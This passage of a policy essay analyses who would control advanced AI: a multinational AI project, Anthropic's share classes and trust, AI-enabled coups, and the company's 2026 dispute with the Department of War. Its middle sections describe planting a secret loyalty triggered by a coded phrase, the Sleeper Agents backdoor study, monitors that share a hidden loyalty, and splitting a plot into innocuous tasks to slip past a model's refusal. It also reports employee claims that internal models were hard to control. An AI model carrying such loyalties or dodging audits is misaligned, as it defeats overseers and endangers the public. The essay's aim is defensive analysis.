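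Intelsat's history raises a more ordinary worry, that members might keep the project's gains for themselves. Pelton, who worked for both COMSAT and Intelsat, reports that the yearly price of a voice circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s. The national telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat had little reason to pass the savings on, and many kept their prices high. He considers this the organisation's basic weakness. Competitors eventually ended Intelsat's dominance of the market, and its members privatised it in 2001. Members of the project Forethought proposes would also own it and share its profits, but they would have agreed to ban competing projects.

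The argument for a monopoly is that several projects might be worse, because if five companies are weeks apart, none can safely pause unless the others do. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that sets out only the case against centralisation, accepts that having many developers may make high safety standards harder to maintain. But a government can regulate all the companies in its territory without merging them, for example by ordering them to pause together. A merger also might not slow the race with China, which could respond by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the model.

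Most of this depends on how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. If a leading project could get years ahead of everyone within months, competition would not protect the public for long, because one competitor would soon win. It would then be better to have nine governments in charge than one company or one president. If progress is slower, rivals can keep up and keep watching one another, and a monopoly would remove that protection. Partly for this reason, the plan's author has become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will accelerate only modestly, and that companies will make AI follow human intentions because customers want them to.

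On balance, Forethought's plan looks better than a US-only project but worse than several well-regulated companies, as long as regulators can actually make those companies pause. It makes most sense as a plan to keep ready in case a government decides to centralise. Even then, nobody should sign the draft treaty as it stands, because it lacks the strongest checks.

### The people outside

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population and would start with at least 67% of the votes. Forethought's author calls this unrepresentative and unjust but thinks it may be the only way to get the United States to share any control.

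*AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if its technology let it disarm everyone else. It favours giving countries fixed shares of votes, because with one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens. With one vote per country, each of about 100 small states would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Both objections are fair, but they don't justify 52%, because a fixed share based on today's population would avoid both problems and give the United States about 4%.

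The paper also argues that most of the benefit comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. This comparison makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views, but it is a poor measure of safety. A farmer in Nigeria gains little from a hundred million people on other continents having a say if none of them loses anything when the project treats her badly.

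Another argument is that including everyone might make the project more authoritarian. Forethought reports that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But the question was about people's own countries, and someone who would like a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one in charge of the world's AI. Also, if one country has 52% of the votes, the coalition will stay democratic only if that country does.

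In return, outsiders would get shares from the reserved 10%. If AGI made the world vastly richer, even a small part of that 10% could be worth more to a poor country than all its present exports. But the shares would bring little influence. If every country were in good standing, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of all shares. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a board seat, so India would not have one unless it bought more shares.

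A country outside the project could also lose its income and its access to AI, because whether it is in good standing is a major decision that the founders could make with their own votes. The promise not to violate its sovereignty would come from the same governments that the promise was meant to restrain. Outsiders would be safer if an independent court decided who had broken the rules, and if the project paid their share into a fund that its members could not freeze. A global assembly chosen by lottery could speak for them, but without a guaranteed place in the treaty it could only make requests.

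The founders would hire a company to build the AI, so even they would depend on managers and engineers they had not chosen. These employees would handle the models every day, long before any government held a part of the key.

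## Control of a leading AI company, with Anthropic as the case

A company that builds the most powerful AI can use it before anyone else and may decide never to release it. Its leaders could then command an AI workforce that no government or rival could match. The company's internal rules, such as who can dismiss the chief executive, would affect people worldwide who have never used its products.

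In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely, because these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some want to stop training new models, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

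Using a model only internally would keep its dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also give a few executives an advantage that nobody outside the company could measure. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that has downsides. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

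### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
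| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders use their single F share to elect the other three and decide most other shareholder votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company but has no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

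The founders can lose this control in two ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them cannot agree on how to vote the F share, its votes follow those of the A shares. The F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, so four could leave without ending it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but this would not weaken the F share, because its votes do not depend on how much equity they own.

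### Who could remove whom

Suppose the trust's four directors discover that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is using an internal model to gain political power. They could dismiss him by four votes to three. He would probably remain a director, because the founders control that seat, and he would keep his part in the F share.

The plan needs all four of the trust's directors, but in late October 2026 one of their seats was empty, so the trust's appointees had only three of the six votes. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie. If that rule survived the sale, Amodei could have used it to keep his job, unless a conflict-of-interest rule stopped him from voting.

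The trust also lacks full control over one of its four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. If the trust picks somebody for this "designated" seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and leave the decision to Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

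If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

| Position | Who fills it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | A majority of the board |
| Four directors | The trust | The trust, with a possible employee vote on one seat |
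| Three directors | The founders, through the F share | The founders, at the next election |
| Trustee | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |

Employees know more about the company than any trustee, and could protect it from trustees who had been bribed or threatened. But many of them would lose money if the trust stopped a profitable model. OpenAI's employees had a decisive influence in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, but a board with a better reason could have met the same resistance.

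If AI came to do most of a company's work, its board would have less to fear from a staff revolt, but so would a chief executive who wanted to do something the staff considered wrong.

The public does not appear in the table, though a golden share of the kind One Project proposes would add it. For now, the trustees are the nearest thing Anthropic has to outside overseers, and they choose their own successors. This makes it harder for the founders to replace them, but it also means voters could do nothing about a bad trustee. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

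### Who can amend the trust

The rules for changing the trust itself are less clear. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original rules. The trustees could agree to a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that described a similar power for investors.

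It is unclear whether this power survived the share sale. Loops notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. The charter that loops examined gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any power to do so would have to be in the agreement.

The size of the required majority matters a great deal, and so does which shares count. Suppose a change needs a fixed majority of the general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so nobody could reach the majority without them. To reach it, they would need the following support from holders of A shares.

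| Majority required | Extra votes needed | Share of all A votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16.6 points | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 points | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 points | 70% |

The founders also own A shares, about 240 million each, so they would need somewhat less help than this from other investors. The trust would be a weak check on them if the threshold is two-thirds, but fairly secure if it is 85%. Anthropic could show which threshold applies by publishing the agreement.

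### Choosing directors and controlling models

Even a secure trust would have little direct control over what Anthropic does with a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace directors, which could take weeks. Frazier also found no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

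OpenAI has a clearer rule. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. Its chair sits only on the foundation's board, although many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

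An executive could misuse a model without releasing it. A committee that can only stop releases might never hear about the most dangerous use, so the company should also need the committee's approval before using powerful models internally.

### How a few people could take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They start from the point Hadshar made in her interview, that a coup needs many willing people. They then identify three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others depend on. And a few people could have sole access to the best AI for designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy.

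Secret loyalty is the danger most specific to an AI company. Suppose an executive adds examples to a model's training data that teach it to behave normally until it sees a coded phrase, and then to serve him. The model later helps to train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Ministries and armed forces buy the successor, test it thoroughly and find nothing, because none of their tests contains the phrase. On the day of the coup, the army's planning system sends units to the wrong places, even though the executive has never commanded any soldiers.

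Some of these steps are already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that pursues a person's interests for months in situations nobody foresaw.

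The argument also depends on how much work governments hand over to AI. A general whose officers still plan without AI would notice absurd orders. Rivals might expose a disloyal model, which is one of Forethought's reasons for doubting a monopoly. A plotter also has to trust his own system. If the strongest models are as hard to control as the employees told Mills, the plotter could not be sure a model would stay loyal to him after the coup. This should deter a careful person, but probably not a reckless one.

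### Audits, signatures, logs and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to have outsiders audit their models for secret loyalties. Ordinary testing is not enough, because a loyalty could be triggered by a coded phrase. If the phrase consists of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Auditors therefore need to examine how the model was trained and what happens inside it.

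*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) suggests how much this access helps. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody in control of the company was trying to mislead them. Auditors would also need a way to confirm that the model a ministry receives is the one they examined.

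Another remedy is to require several people to authorise dangerous actions, such as changing the training data or running a model without its usual restrictions. If three people each had a 10% chance of approving an improper request, and they decided independently, all three would approve only one in 1,000 such requests. But if all three feared the same chief executive, the chance could be close to 10%, so at least one of them should answer to somebody else, such as the board's safety committee.

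A company can also log every internal use of its models. A log might show that one executive had set 50,000 copies to work on a project nobody else had heard of. The log only helps if somebody reads it in time, and no person could read the work of 50,000 agents. An AI would have to do most of the reading, and if it came from the same company, it might be secretly loyal to the same executive. Keeping a copy of the log outside the company would stop an executive from deleting the evidence, but the copy would attract spies. Anyone who could exempt a project from logging could hide it, so exemptions need several signatures.

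Wider access, by contrast, leaves the company's leaders with the same AI but gives other people AI that can match it. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could use a strong model to look for plots and to defend their computers. Fisher's proposal to give Congress AI as strong as the executive branch's follows the same reasoning.

This remedy conflicts most directly with the fears of the employees who spoke to Mills. Giving everyone a model that can break into well-defended networks could cause great harm, but if only its maker has it, nobody else can keep up. A reasonable compromise would be to give the public a restricted model and give the full one to a few independent institutions with good security, including at least one auditor and one body that answers to the legislature. These institutions should get access when internal use begins, because otherwise an executive would have months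 to act before anybody could check on him.

### Can a model refuse its maker?

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tries to make Claude an obstacle to a coup, with reasoning close to that of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one or more of the many hands a coup needs, and to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

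The constitution has an absolute rule against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should judge whether people are gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. A company that wins customers with a better product passes these tests, while a president who ignores a court order does not. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as a sign that someone has manipulated it.

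The rule limits only what Claude does. It does not tell Claude to prevent coups by any means available, which is sensible, because a model that acted against every politician it suspected would endanger democracy. This limit also means that Claude can do little about a coup that somebody carries out with another model.

A plotter could try to keep Claude from recognising a plan by dividing it into 500 tasks and giving each to a separate copy. One copy would compare the fuel supplies of army bases and another would draft an emergency broadcast, and both tasks would look innocent. A human conspiracy can be divided in the same way, but its members talk to one another outside their work and might piece the plan together.

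The most serious objection is that Anthropic trains the model that is supposed to refuse it. An executive who controlled training could remove the refusal. The constitution would not prevent this, because under its terms Claude should not resist retraining or shutdown. If Claude had strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic, it should stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or escape. The constitution is also written for general-use Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It may therefore not apply to the internal models that would be most useful in a coup.

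If Claude resisted retraining by anyone it considered illegitimate, nobody could correct it when it misjudged who was legitimate. Today's training methods are too unreliable to take that risk, so Anthropic's choice to keep Claude correctable seems right. But it means that Claude's refusal can be no more reliable than the rules about who may retrain it.

The clauses are still useful because they could stop a customer, a manager without authority over training, or someone with stolen access to Claude. A chief executive would first need engineers to build an obedient version, and any of them could be a witness. Audits and shared authorisation would make this work much harder to hide. The public had little part in writing these clauses or the companies' other rules for their models, but anyone can read the clauses and ask why Anthropic has changed one.

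### The dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department was already using Claude on classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million.

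The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. It did not, and that day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The designation kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. It accepted the "lawful use" standard but said the agreement also protected against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

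Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and scheduled a hearing for 19 May. As of April, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained barred from the department's contracts. Neither court had made a final decision, and later rulings may have changed this.

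The government's case rests on accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress to decide how to defend the country, and they did not elect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The department argued that it did not need a supplier's permission because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and it had its own rules for autonomous weapons. A commander also cannot safely depend on software whose maker may object in the middle of a war. The government's case gets stronger as Anthropic's models become more powerful, because a company with the only AI able to stop a cyberattack could use its contract terms to dictate policy to a government.

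Anthropic answered that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. It also argued that current law does not adequately address AI surveillance. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A company is normally free to decide what it sells. The department could cancel the contract and buy from a competitor, which would take some time and money. The designation went further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with other companies and showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused.

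Anthropic seems right that a government should not punish a supplier for declining a contract or criticising its terms, and the government seems right that a company should not have the last word on how an elected government uses force. Both principles can hold as long as the government has other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would be a much stronger check on the state, but its executives would also have a power that voters could not take away.

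The case gives mixed evidence on whether a company can restrain a state. Anthropic kept its limits and persuaded one judge to protect it, but it could not prevent the department from turning to a competitor. The founders did not yet have the F share when Anthropic refused. The share could make another refusal easier, because investors who feared losing government business could not outvote the founders, but it would give no more say to investors who wanted to keep the limits. By 29 September Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives for a meeting with Trump, as a photograph published with Lichtenberg's article shows.

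Congress could write both exceptions into law. A law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for example, would bind every supplier and agency, be enforceable in court, and still apply if Anthropic changed its mind.
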